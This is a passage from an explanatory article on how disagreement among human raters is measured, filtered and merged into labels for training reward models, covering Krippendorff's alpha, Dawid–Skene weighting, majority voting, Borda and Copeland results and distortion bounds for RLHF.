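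But a high alpha may only show that the raters are alike. In the earlier example, group A rated three responses 7, 5 and 1, and group B rated them 1, 4 and 7. Using squared differences, a pool of two raters from A has an alpha of 1, and a pool with one rater from each group has an alpha of −0.65. Nobody in either pool was careless, and every rater might give the same scores next month. A developer who took alpha as a measure of quality would choose the first pool, which leaves out group B's opinions.

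Instructions can also produce high agreement among raters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a team that classified television programmes by how violent they were. The team's strict definitions led to high agreement, but they also put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Harvey and colleagues note more generally that raters may agree because they share a flawed assumption or have misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

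A low alpha is just as hard to interpret on its own. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning. When the same people rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. These raters had stable opinions that differed from each other's.

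### Repeats, rewording and order

The usual check on a single rater is test–retest, which means showing them some items again later and comparing their answers. In a pairwise comparison, the rater's consistency is the share of repeated pairs on which they choose the same response, and guessing would give 50%. For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't just remember their answers. At 50 cents a rating, 500 repeats would add $250 to a 10,000-rating project.

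They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who is guessing but not to rank the other raters. With 20 repeats, a person whose true consistency is 80% could easily score from 65% to 95%. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that lengthening the task with repeats can make raters tired and careless, which would lower the consistency the developer wants to measure.

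Rewording an item tests whether raters respond to its substance rather than its phrasing. The developer writes two versions and gives them to different raters, or gives both to the same rater in separate sessions. The first design is cheaper, but a gap between the versions may come from differences between the raters. Equivalent versions are also hard to write. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are not equivalent. They accept "harmfulness" and "dangerous" as equivalent, though a rater could reasonably call an insult harmful but not dangerous.

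Randomising the order of the responses also reveals raters who choose by position. Someone who always picks the response on the left will look perfectly consistent if a repeated pair keeps its original layout, but will contradict every earlier choice if the developer swaps the two responses. Developers should vary the order of the items too, because a mildly rude reply may look worse after ten polite ones.

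Raters sometimes change their answers because they have become better at the task. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies this learning by having people label the same texts before and after a project. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. In the first round, correlations between raters had ranged from 0.09 to 0.24. In the second, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.68, more closely than either rater's new scores matched their own old ones. They had probably come to understand the task in a similar way. Discarding these raters for inconsistency would have been a mistake, and their second scores may be the better ones to keep.

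### Separating noise from signal

Kraus and Kroll advise deciding what disagreement means before collecting ratings. They divide tasks into three types. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise and the developer should remove it. Identifying what a blurry picture shows allows some reasonable disagreement, even with good guidelines. Judging whether a text is sexist draws on raters' own experience and beliefs, so their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to know.

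Raters still make mistakes on subjective tasks. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot in which the developer reads the disagreements and asks whether clearer instructions would resolve them. They also advise training raters with practice items and keeping tasks short, because tired people make errors. But they warn against trying to define a vague concept exhaustively, as the television researchers did. Training carries a similar risk. If feedback on the practice items teaches raters what the researchers find sexist, agreement will rise, but the ratings will reflect less of the raters' own judgement. Correcting raters only on the mechanics of the task would reduce this risk.

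These steps left a lot unresolved in Kraus and Kroll's own case study. Two filters for a company chatbot blocked different questions, so Kraus and Kroll showed 50 of the questions that only one filter blocked to 80 people who resembled the chatbot's users. The participants judged whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. Their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21. The study didn't repeat any questions, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from settled differences of opinion. Kraus and Kroll averaged the roughly 16 answers to each question, found that most averages leaned towards "yes", and chose the stricter filter. They didn't ask participants whether they wanted the chatbot to refuse those questions.

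### Raters under strain

Working conditions might also move a whole pool's ratings in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who spend long periods with distressing material may start to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Suppose strain affects a fraction f of the ratings and raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by δ. The share choosing it across all ratings then rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% share becomes 53%, and the reward model scores the validating reply about 0.12 points higher than the alternative.

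Collecting more ratings won't average away errors that raters share. If raters with the same employer and workload also make correlated judgements, a large pool contains less information than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is illustrative, and nobody has measured it for this kind of work.

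The paper proposes an audit and reports no rater data of its own. It shows mathematically that a shift of this kind would survive averaging, but not that such a shift exists. Most of the evidence of psychological strain it cites comes from content moderators, and it acknowledges that direct evidence about people who compare model outputs is limited. The planned pilot would measure emotional language in three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, on 200 prompts. The paper states that this pilot cannot show whether rater state caused any difference, and the preference ratings for that model's new comparisons came from another AI model, GPT-4o.

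A company could test more directly whether distressing work affects raters' preferences. It could have raters make the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift, randomly assign them distressing or neutral work in between (with ethical review), and check whether their preferences change. Simply repeating the comparisons would miss the effect if the rater was under the same strain both times.

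### Whether filtering removes some groups more than others

The main objection to removing inconsistent raters is that some groups may fail the checks more often. For example, people who work in a second language or rarely encounter the topic might change their ratings more when the wording changes. Suppose a pool has 80 raters from group A and 20 from group B, and a filter removes eight from each. The filter removes only 16% of the pool, but group B's share falls from 20% to 14%.

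Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether race, sex, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures predicted the inconsistency ratios of 97 PluriHarms raters. They found only small effects and concluded that inconsistency isn't specific to particular demographic groups. That conclusion is too strong for the data. The estimated difference for women was 0.044, which is small relative to the average ratio of just under 0.9 but about half the standard deviation between raters, roughly 0.09. If that estimate is correct, and assuming equal numbers of women and men and a bell-shaped spread, a filter at the median would remove roughly 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The estimate is uncertain, and the true difference could be zero or about twice as large. The test also used the ratio rather than repeated ratings, so it doesn't show who would be inconsistent when rating the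 same items again.

A developer can check for this before discarding anything. It should calculate each group's removal rate with a confidence interval, since eight removals out of 20 could easily be chance. It should then compare the final labels from all the raters, from those who pass the filter, and from a pool that lost the same number of raters at random. If the filter changes more labels than random removal does, and mostly on items where the groups disagree, it is probably removing opinions along with noise. Kraus and Kroll excluded six of their 86 recruits for failing an attention check but don't report how many came from each group, so readers can't calculate the removal rates.

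If one group fails more often, the developer should look at the test items first, because a reworded prompt may be ambiguous in that group's variety of English. Dropping only the unstable ratings discards less data than dropping the raters who gave them, and an "unsure" option lets raters withhold an opinion they don't have. Reweighting can restore the group's share of the pool. In the example above, each remaining B rater would get a weight of 1.4 and each A rater about 0.93. Reweighting assumes that the 12 B raters who passed think like the eight who didn't, which the developer can partly test by comparing the two sets of raters on items that both answered consistently.

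## Combining several raters' labels into one

Some disagreement remains even after a developer has dealt with careless and unstable ratings. If three raters call a reply harmless and two call it harmful, the developer can record the majority's answer, give some raters more weight than others, or ask people to settle the dispute. Each method produces one label, but they treat the two dissenting raters differently.

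### Majority voting and the jury theorem

The best argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The earlier example had three independent raters who were each right 70% of the time. With five such raters, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time. This assumes that the question has one right answer, that each rater has a better than even chance of finding it, and that the raters' errors are independent. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding raters makes the majority right less often.

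Raters who work alone can't copy each other, but their votes may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated because raters see the same evidence, share a language and concepts, and work under similar conditions. Suppose one reply in five contains a convincing falsehood, and each rater judges those replies correctly 30% of the time and the rest 80% of the time, which still averages 70%. A majority of five is now right 79% of the time. Adding more raters helps very little. The majority's accuracy never rises above about 81%, and it settles at 80% for very large panels, because their majorities almost always get the misleading replies wrong.

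This example also shows why the second and third assumptions are rarely both true. The raters' errors are independent only if we look at the misleading replies separately from the others, and on the misleading ones the raters do worse than chance.

Questions of taste or value may have no right answer, so majority voting on them needs another defence, such as fairness. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to every vote. Responding positively means that a voter who switches options can break a tie but never helps the option they left. This argument applies to questions of both taste and fact, but it only concerns fairness among the people who vote.

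### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts all raters equally, even though some are better than others. Measuring each rater's accuracy directly requires the right answers, and a developer who had those would have little need for raters. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the answers. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors took the same patients' histories and recorded different things.

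The method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters:

1. Guess the right label for every item, usually by taking the majority's answer.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate how often the rater errs.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If there are two possible labels and a rater is equally accurate on both, the rater's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated accuracy. A rater with 50% accuracy gets a weight of zero, one with 70% gets 0.85, and one with 90% gets 2.2, so one rater with 90% accuracy can outvote two with 70%.

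The full model estimates more than a single accuracy. For each rater, it estimates the chance of each answer given each possible right label, and it also estimates how common each label is. Then

The probability that label k is right, given the votes, is proportional to the share of items with label k, multiplied by the probability of each rater's answer if k is right.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two of the three raters choose category 1 for one item.

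| Rater | Answer | Chance of this answer if category 1 is right | Chance of this answer if category 2 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying each column by the category's share gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2. The probability of category 1 is therefore only 11%, even though two of the three raters chose it. This is partly because category 1 is rare, but the probability would be only 34% even if both categories were equally common, because the third rater is much more reliable than the others.

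The model can also use labels from raters who are wrong in predictable ways. When there are two labels, someone who always picks the wrong one provides as much information as someone who is always right. Someone who answers "category 1" 90% of the time regardless of the item provides no information, so the formula gives that vote no weight. Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to decide which dictionary sense a word had in a given sentence, with up to 25 online raters per sentence. The model gave most labels a high probability, even for words on which trained raters had shown low agreement, and the ratings cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

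Researchers still use the method. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to merge the labels of two language models, starting from 400 human labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when raters seem to have different systematic biases. The paper also describes GLAD, an extension that estimates each item's difficulty, so that a mistake on a hard item counts less against a rater. *DAiSEE* (2016) applied the method to less clear-cut judgements, using it to settle how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated viewers in short video clips were.

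### When a difference in values looks like error

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one right label and that raters err independently given that label (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). Its results can be badly wrong when raters disagree because they have different values.

Suppose three raters from group A and two from group B judge whether 20 replies are harmful. All five agree on ten replies. On the other ten, the A raters all give the same answer and both B raters give the opposite one. Within each set of ten, the A raters call five replies harmful and five harmless.

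The method starts from the majority's answers, which are always group A's. The A raters match these answers on all 20 replies. The B raters match them on only ten, so their estimated accuracy is 50% and their weight is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The next round produces the same labels, so the method stops, having treated the B raters' different values as a lack of skill.

The result also looks far more certain than the 3–2 vote would suggest. Software often adds small counts to each rater's record so that nobody's estimated accuracy is exactly 100%. If it adds one right and one wrong answer, each A rater's estimated accuracy is 21 out of 22, or odds of 21 to 1. Three A raters who agree then give odds of more than 9,000 to 1. The B raters can even lose when they are on the majority side. If one A rater joins them in calling a new reply harmful, the vote is 3–2 for "harmful", but the other two A raters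 carry more weight, so the label is "harmless".

The votes don't show that group A is right. If the developer starts from the B raters' answers instead, the method estimates that the A raters are 50% accurate and converges just as confidently on group B's labels. Group A's solution fits the votes better overall, but only because group A has more raters. GLAD could attribute the disagreement to item difficulty instead of rater error, but it would still assume that each item has one correct label.

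Evidence suggests that this confusion also occurs with real raters. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of scoring raters' reliability on subjective questions. MACE, which is related to the Dawid–Skene model, estimates how often each rater gives the true answer instead of following some habit. The other two, CrowdTruth and average agreement, give raters higher scores the more they agree with other raters. The test required datasets in which spammers, meaning raters who didn't do the task properly, had already been identified. Only two of the 22 datasets considered were suitable: safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers.

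The researchers removed the lowest-scoring raters and checked whether these were the spammers. In the survey, no method sorted raters more accurately than keeping everyone. In the safety data, MACE and average agreement helped slightly when they removed at most about 4% of raters. When more than about 5% were removed, all the methods eventually moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters.

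Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always chooses the most popular answer agrees with other raters fairly often, unlike an honest dissenter. The study shows that methods similar to the Dawid–Skene model misclassify dissent as bad work. But it removed raters instead of weighting them and didn't test the model itself, so it can't show how often that model discounts real opinions.

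### Looking for minorities in the votes

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, try to solve both problems at once, weighting raters without known answers and detecting groups with minority views. Their raters compare two short clips of a simulated robot and choose the better one. The method records each choice as +1 or −1 and measures how every pair of raters' choices vary together. From this table (a covariance matrix) it extracts the strongest shared pattern (the leading eigenvector), which gives each rater i a weight v_i. The merged label is

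sign of the sum over raters of v_i × vote_i.

Raters get large weights if they usually vote with the others and weights near zero if they vote erratically. The merged labels then train a reward model, which trains the robot.

All the raters were simulated. In the main experiments, they shared one goal but made mistakes, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The researchers generated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 raters. The weighted labels were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when some raters were much more accurate than others. Robots trained on the weighted labels also performed better in a crowd of 15 chosen because its accuracy gap was about four points, but there was little difference in a crowd chosen because its gap was small.

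To test for minority views, the researchers simulated 11 raters who wanted a robot to run forward and four who wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 steps of training, the weights separated the two groups at about zero. After 100,000 steps they no longer did, because the robot had learned to do both and the raters no longer disagreed. With 110 raters in the majority and 40 in the minority, a clustering program found the two groups from the earlier robot's behaviour. When the researchers merged each group's votes separately, about 1% of the minority's labels and none of the majority's were wrong.

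This is a promising way to notice that a crowd is divided, but a low weight alone doesn't show that a rater holds a minority view. In the example with groups A and B, the ten agreements cancel out the ten disagreements, so this method also gives the B raters a weight of zero, about the same as someone who guesses. A developer can tell minority raters from guessers by checking whether the low-weight raters agree with each other, as the B raters do and guessers don't. Raters with negative weights fare even worse if the developer merges everyone's votes, because the formula counts their choices in reverse.

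The method also assumes that most raters share one goal and that every rater judges every pair. Having every rater judge every pair would be expensive for language models. Even InstructGPT's developers paid for only one judgement on most comparisons. Chhan and colleagues plan to test the method with human raters, who may not divide cleanly into two groups.

### Discussion and expert adjudication

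A developer can also ask people to resolve disputed items. In a discussion, raters first label the items alone, then see where they differ, explain their reasons and label the items again. In adjudication, a more experienced person reads the item and the conflicting labels, ideally along with the raters' reasons, and chooses the final label.

Discussion and adjudication should both work best when a rater is missing information. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes two relevant findings. Experts familiar with how a community used language made better-informed judgements of gang-related tweets than people without that background. In another study, raters were less likely to call text in African-American English offensive if they knew it was in that dialect or that the writer was probably Black. These findings concern knowledge rather than discussion, but a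 fellow rater or an adjudicator could supply the same information.

An adjudicator's expertise won't settle most differences in taste. In the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sampled, length was a factor more often than errors were. An adjudicator can establish that a reply gives the wrong date, but someone who likes short answers can understand every argument for a long one and still prefer the short one. The expert who decides such a case adds one more preference, and another expert might decide differently. A developer can test this by giving the same disputed items to two adjudicators who can't see each other's decisions. If they often disagree, adjudication is mostly a choice of whose preference to use as the label.

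Discussion also creates a risk of conformity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deliberation immediately makes people influence one another, even if their final votes are secret. In the earlier example of five raters who were each right 70% of the time, if four adopt the first speaker's answer, the panel is unanimous but right only 70% of the time, instead of 83.7%.

When raters discuss a question of values, a 3–2 split between A and B becomes a 5–0 vote if the two who chose B give way, and the final label doesn't show that anyone disagreed. The two may have changed their minds, or they may have wanted to finish the task or avoid an argument. The developer should therefore keep the original labels, collect written reasons before the discussion, and hold the second vote in private. It can also ask the raters to judge similar items alone a few weeks later. If the two return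 to their earlier answers, they probably went along with the majority without being persuaded.

### Who loses when labels are merged

A small group rarely decides a label under majority voting. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a large rater pool and each item goes to five raters at random. About a third of the items will have no rater from the group, and its members will form a majority on only about 6%. If they consistently disagree with everyone else, the majority label will match their view only on that 6%.

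Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz raised this problem in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021). According to Fleisig and colleagues' summary of the work, merged labels match the opinions of White raters better than those of Black raters because typical pools contain too few Black raters. Publishing each rater's labels lets other researchers see what merging removed.

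*When the Majority is Wrong* focuses on the people a text might demean. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein argue that these people are usually well placed to judge whether the text is harmful, because they would suffer the harm and tend to know more about it. If they disagree with the majority, their dissent is a reason to look at the text again. Dawid–Skene weighting does nearly the opposite, because it tends to give less weight to raters who disagree with the consensus.

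The researchers used the same online comments as the jury learning project, rated from 0 to 4. They trained one model to predict how a particular person would rate a comment, given the person's demographics and answers about their online experiences, and another to predict which group the comment targeted. Together, the models estimated how members of that group would rate the comment.

For raters who belonged to the targeted group, the system's estimate of their average rating was off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. The system also better predicted disagreement within the targeted group, whose members don't all think alike. Across all raters, three pieces of personal information (race, whether the person considered toxic posts a problem, and which social media they used) predicted ratings about as well as the full set of demographics.

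These results show that a model can partly predict the opinions of the people a comment attacks. The prediction errors don't measure how often a majority overrules those people. The system also has to identify whom the comment targets. When the researchers checked 100 comments by hand, it had identified exactly the right groups in 58% and was at least partly right in 81%. They recommend using the predictions to flag comments for human review, and warn against using them instead of recruiting raters from the groups concerned.

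### When raters accept more than one answer

Choosing a single winner can discard answers that most raters accept, even when no minority has been outvoted. In the Malaysian study, *Hidden Consensus*, 232 responses across 107 prompts had majority support, and keeping one per prompt would discard 126 of them.

One prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a reply with practical advice for corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business customs. A single-winner rule would keep only the practical advice, although most participants accepted both replies.

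As noted earlier, independent ratings would produce about as many prompts with two or more majority-supported responses, so the count alone can't show that participants hold coherent group views. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, a rate of p = 0.649. If every rating were an independent draw at that rate, the chance that a response would win at least two of three votes would be

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.717.

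The chance that at least two of a prompt's three responses would do so is then

3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ = 0.805.

That would be about 86 prompts, and the study found 85. A stricter standard gives a similar result. All three participants accepted the same two or more responses on 23 prompts, and we would expect about 20 if each person accepted each response independently at that response's own acceptance rate. These similar totals don't prove that people accepted responses at random, because shared views could also produce them.

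Chua and colleagues also argue that choosing a single winner for each prompt makes support look lopsided. The responses labelled A, B and C had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts, but won on 57, 36 and 14. Most of A's lead may come from breaking ties in alphabetical order. On 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most votes, so an arbitrary rule decided the winner. If votes were independent and ties went to the earlier letter, A would win about 58 prompts, B 35 and C 14, almost exactly the reported numbers.

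The researchers checked whether some participants were accepting responses indiscriminately. Those who accepted more responses were no less likely to choose ones with majority support (correlation −0.09). But each participant supplied one of the three votes, so a response they accepted needed only one more to reach a majority. If the other two participants voted independently at the overall acceptance rate, about 88% of the responses that any participant accepted would have reached a majority. The check therefore can't distinguish shared opinions from general permissiveness.

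Better evidence would come from patterns across prompts. If participants hold coherent views, the same people should keep accepting replies that take a particular position, such as favouring regional autonomy, and rejecting those that oppose it. Chua and colleagues' data are too sparse to test this well. Only three people rated each prompt, and the researchers assigned them at random rather than by background. Five team members labelled the replies' positions but didn't resolve their disagreements. A larger study could give each prompt to many people from groups likely to differ, then test whether their acceptances follow these positions more closely than their overall acceptance rates would predict.

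## Training a model on the agreed labels

A developer fits a reward model by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores predict the choices in the training data. For the Bradley–Terry model, the loss on one comparison is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the winner leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two, so confident mistakes cost the most.

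If three of five raters prefer A to B and the training data contain all five votes, the loss is lowest when A's score is 0.41 higher than B's, which corresponds to a 60% chance that A is preferred. If a single majority label replaces the votes, a larger gap always reduces the loss, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops, any penalty for large scores, and what the model learns from other comparisons.

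With two responses, A wins either way. With three or more, the treatment of disagreement can change the winner.

### Three training sets from the same five raters

Suppose three raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z, and two others rank them as Y, Z, X. A developer could build three different training sets from these rankings.

| Comparison | Votes | Pooled training | Majority labels | Unanimity filter |
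|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 3–2 for X | All five votes | X wins | Nothing |
| X or Z | 3–2 for X | All five votes | X wins | Nothing |
| Y or Z | 5–0 for Y | All five votes | Y wins | Y wins |
| Highest score | | Y | X | Unknown |

In pooled training, Y wins 70% of its comparisons, X wins 60% and Z wins 20%. The fitted scores follow that order, with Y 0.31 points above X and X 1.24 points above Z. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer Y to X, when only 40% do. No set of scores could fit all the votes, because matching X's two 3–2 wins would put X 0.41 points above both Y and Z. Y and Z would then be level, even though all five raters prefer Y to Z.

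Y wins only because raters compared it with Z. If the developer had left Z out, X would have beaten Y 3–2. X would also win if the developer kept all three responses but never asked anyone to compare Y with Z. Which responses the developer shows, and how often it pairs them, can therefore decide the result.

With majority labels, X wins both of its comparisons and gets the highest score. The two raters who put X last don't affect this result.

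The unanimity filter keeps only the label that Y is better than Z. A neural reward model will still score X, but by extrapolating from other prompts. If raters agreed on those prompts that longer replies were better, and X happens to be long, X could get the highest score. The developer has trained only on labels the raters agreed on, but the score for X doesn't reflect anyone's judgement of X.

### What voting theory guarantees

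Pooled training behaves this way whenever the developer compares every pair equally often. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, credit the general result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, the rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. Here the Borda count gives Y seven points, X six and Z two. The orders match because the loss reaches its minimum when each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. A response with a higher score is predicted to win more often against every rival, so it must also have more actual wins.

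Pooled training can therefore fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, where a Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. In the example, X is the Condorcet winner but finishes second.

Xiao and colleagues prove that training on a single recorded choice per pair avoids this problem. Their main assumption is that exactly one rater judges each pair, though different raters may judge different pairs, and the choices may form a cycle. Under this assumption, a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score, and if the choices form a consistent ranking, the scores follow it. They suggest that this explains why RLHF works well in practice, because developers usually pay for only one judgement per comparison.

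They extend the result to several raters who each rank every response. If the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, the scores follow the Copeland rule, which orders responses by how many rivals they defeat. In the example, X defeats two, Y defeats one and Z defeats none. This method always ranks a Condorcet winner first, including any response that more than half of the raters put first. If every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score.

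The single-rater result is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is one person. If the developer draws one of the five raters at random for each of the three comparisons, X wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, while Y wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the choices form a cycle and all three responses get the same score. The theorem guarantees that the model will reflect those three judgements, which often differ from what the five raters prefer. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, so single votes from different people probably act more like pooled training, which brings back the Borda problem.

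Both theorems treat each prompt separately and let the reward model give any response any score, but real models have less freedom. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof by Ge and colleagues that when the score must be a linear function of a response's features, the model can rank a response below one that every rater thought was worse. The theorems also guarantee only the order of the scores. A response that wins every recorded comparison has no best finite score, because raising its score always lowers the loss. A small penalty on large scores keeps the score finite without changing the order.

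### How far training can fall short of average welfare

To decide whether X or Y is better, a developer would need to know how strongly the raters feel. Suppose the developer could measure how much each rater values each response, from 0 to 1. The three raters who like X value it at 1, and the other two value Y at 1 and X at 0. If the first three value Y at 0.9, Y's average is 0.94 and X's is 0.6, so Y is much better. If they value Y at only 0.2, every rater's ranking stays the same, but Y's average falls to 0.52 and X is better.

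Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this missing information can cost. They define the distortion of a training method as

distortion = highest average value any permitted model could give users / average value the trained model gives them,

taking the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best model, and a distortion of 3 would mean that users can end up with a third of what was possible.

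Their analysis considers one prompt and an unlimited supply of users, who each value every response somewhere between 0 and 1. Each user chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(the user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(value of A − value of B))).

The number β sets how closely a user's choices follow their values. At β = 5, a user who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99.3% of the time, while a user whose values for the two responses differ by 0.02 chooses the one they value more only 52.5% of the time.

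Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. D is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. More data can't reduce it, because different populations can produce exactly the same votes.

For example, suppose 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.02. With β = 5, the minority's strong preferences cancel out the majority's weaker ones, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special response has a higher average value, 0.048 against 0.019 for each of the others, but it can't be identified from the votes.

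Pooled training can produce more distortion than this minimum. When there is no limit on how far the language model can move from its starting point, pooled training's distortion is at most D squared, or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, or roughly twice D.

The results are much worse when the language model has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in RLHF. Suppose 97% of users value a popular reply at 1, a decent one at 0.2 and a niche one at 0, while the other 3% value the niche reply at 1 and the other two at 0. With β = 5, the decent reply beats the popular one 3.2% of the time, and the niche reply beats it 3.6% of the time. If almost all the comparisons involve the popular reply, the reward model scores the niche reply above the decent one. Yet 71% of users would choose the decent reply over the niche one, and its average value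 is 0.19, compared with 0.03 for the niche reply.

These scores do no harm if the language model can learn to write the popular reply. But if it almost never wrote that reply before fine-tuning, and a penalty keeps it close to its original behavior, it can only write one of the other two, and it will write the niche one. Gölz and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and the same bound applies to DPO in their setting.

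They find that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the minimum D. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head votes, and it doesn't use scores. In the example with five raters, it would always produce X, which wins both of its comparisons by 3–2.

These results are all worst cases, and the exponential one depends on comparing responses from a very different mix than the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the mixes match, an important gap because developers often collect comparisons of their own model's outputs.

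In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) estimated the loss in a milder case, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on these comparisons, and used held-out ratings to measure how well the results served different groups. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have been worth 28% more to its members. A method that gave different groups different mixes reduced this to 1.08. That method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, and it reduces distortion by no longer giving everyone the same result.

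### Training only on what raters agree about

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues) reports that typical alignment datasets reduce several raters' votes to one majority label, and that some prominent developers treat those labels as a gold standard. An agreement filter goes further by removing items that divide raters. HelpSteer2's developers, for example, removed high-disagreement samples from its public release. The filter can allow some disagreement or, at its strictest, require unanimity.

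Unanimity in a small panel is weak evidence that the population agrees. The table shows how often a unanimity filter keeps an item if raters are drawn independently from a population with a given split.

| Split in the population | Kept with three raters | Share of these with the minority's label | Kept with five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 73% | 0.1% | 59% |
| 75–25 | 44% | 4% | 24% |
| 60–40 | 28% | 23% | 9% |

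A developer who keeps only the items on which three raters all agree would keep more than a quarter of the items that split the population 60–40, and nearly a quarter of those would carry the less popular label. In the filtered data, these contested items look the same as items that everyone agrees about. Requiring five raters to agree would let through fewer contested items, but it would also discard 41% of the items on which nine in ten people agree.

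Average agreement can mislead in a similar way. Halpern and colleagues report that an average of 74% of raters per HelpSteer2 comparison chose the majority's answer. This is close to what chance would produce. HelpSteer2 had about 3.5 raters per comparison, and raters who choose at random would average 75% in groups of three and 69% in groups of four.

Filtering also reduces a minority's influence more than voting does. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a large rater pool and always disagrees with everyone else about a certain kind of reply. With three raters per item, the group's view wins the majority vote on about 10% of these items. If a filter keeps only the items with unanimous votes, the group's view is the label on only 1.5% of them. The group's other votes cause the filter to drop items, so they mostly reduce the training data on the subjects the group disagrees about.

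Filtering out disputed examples is easiest to defend when the disagreements come from mistakes, but most of those that Zhang and colleagues studied in *Diverging Preferences* came from differences in taste. Users will still send prompts where tastes differ, and a model trained without such examples has to rely on what it learned from other data. It may be no less confident on these prompts, since even the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on every individual label gave disputed pairs about the same score gaps as agreed ones.

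### Five treatments of disagreement compared

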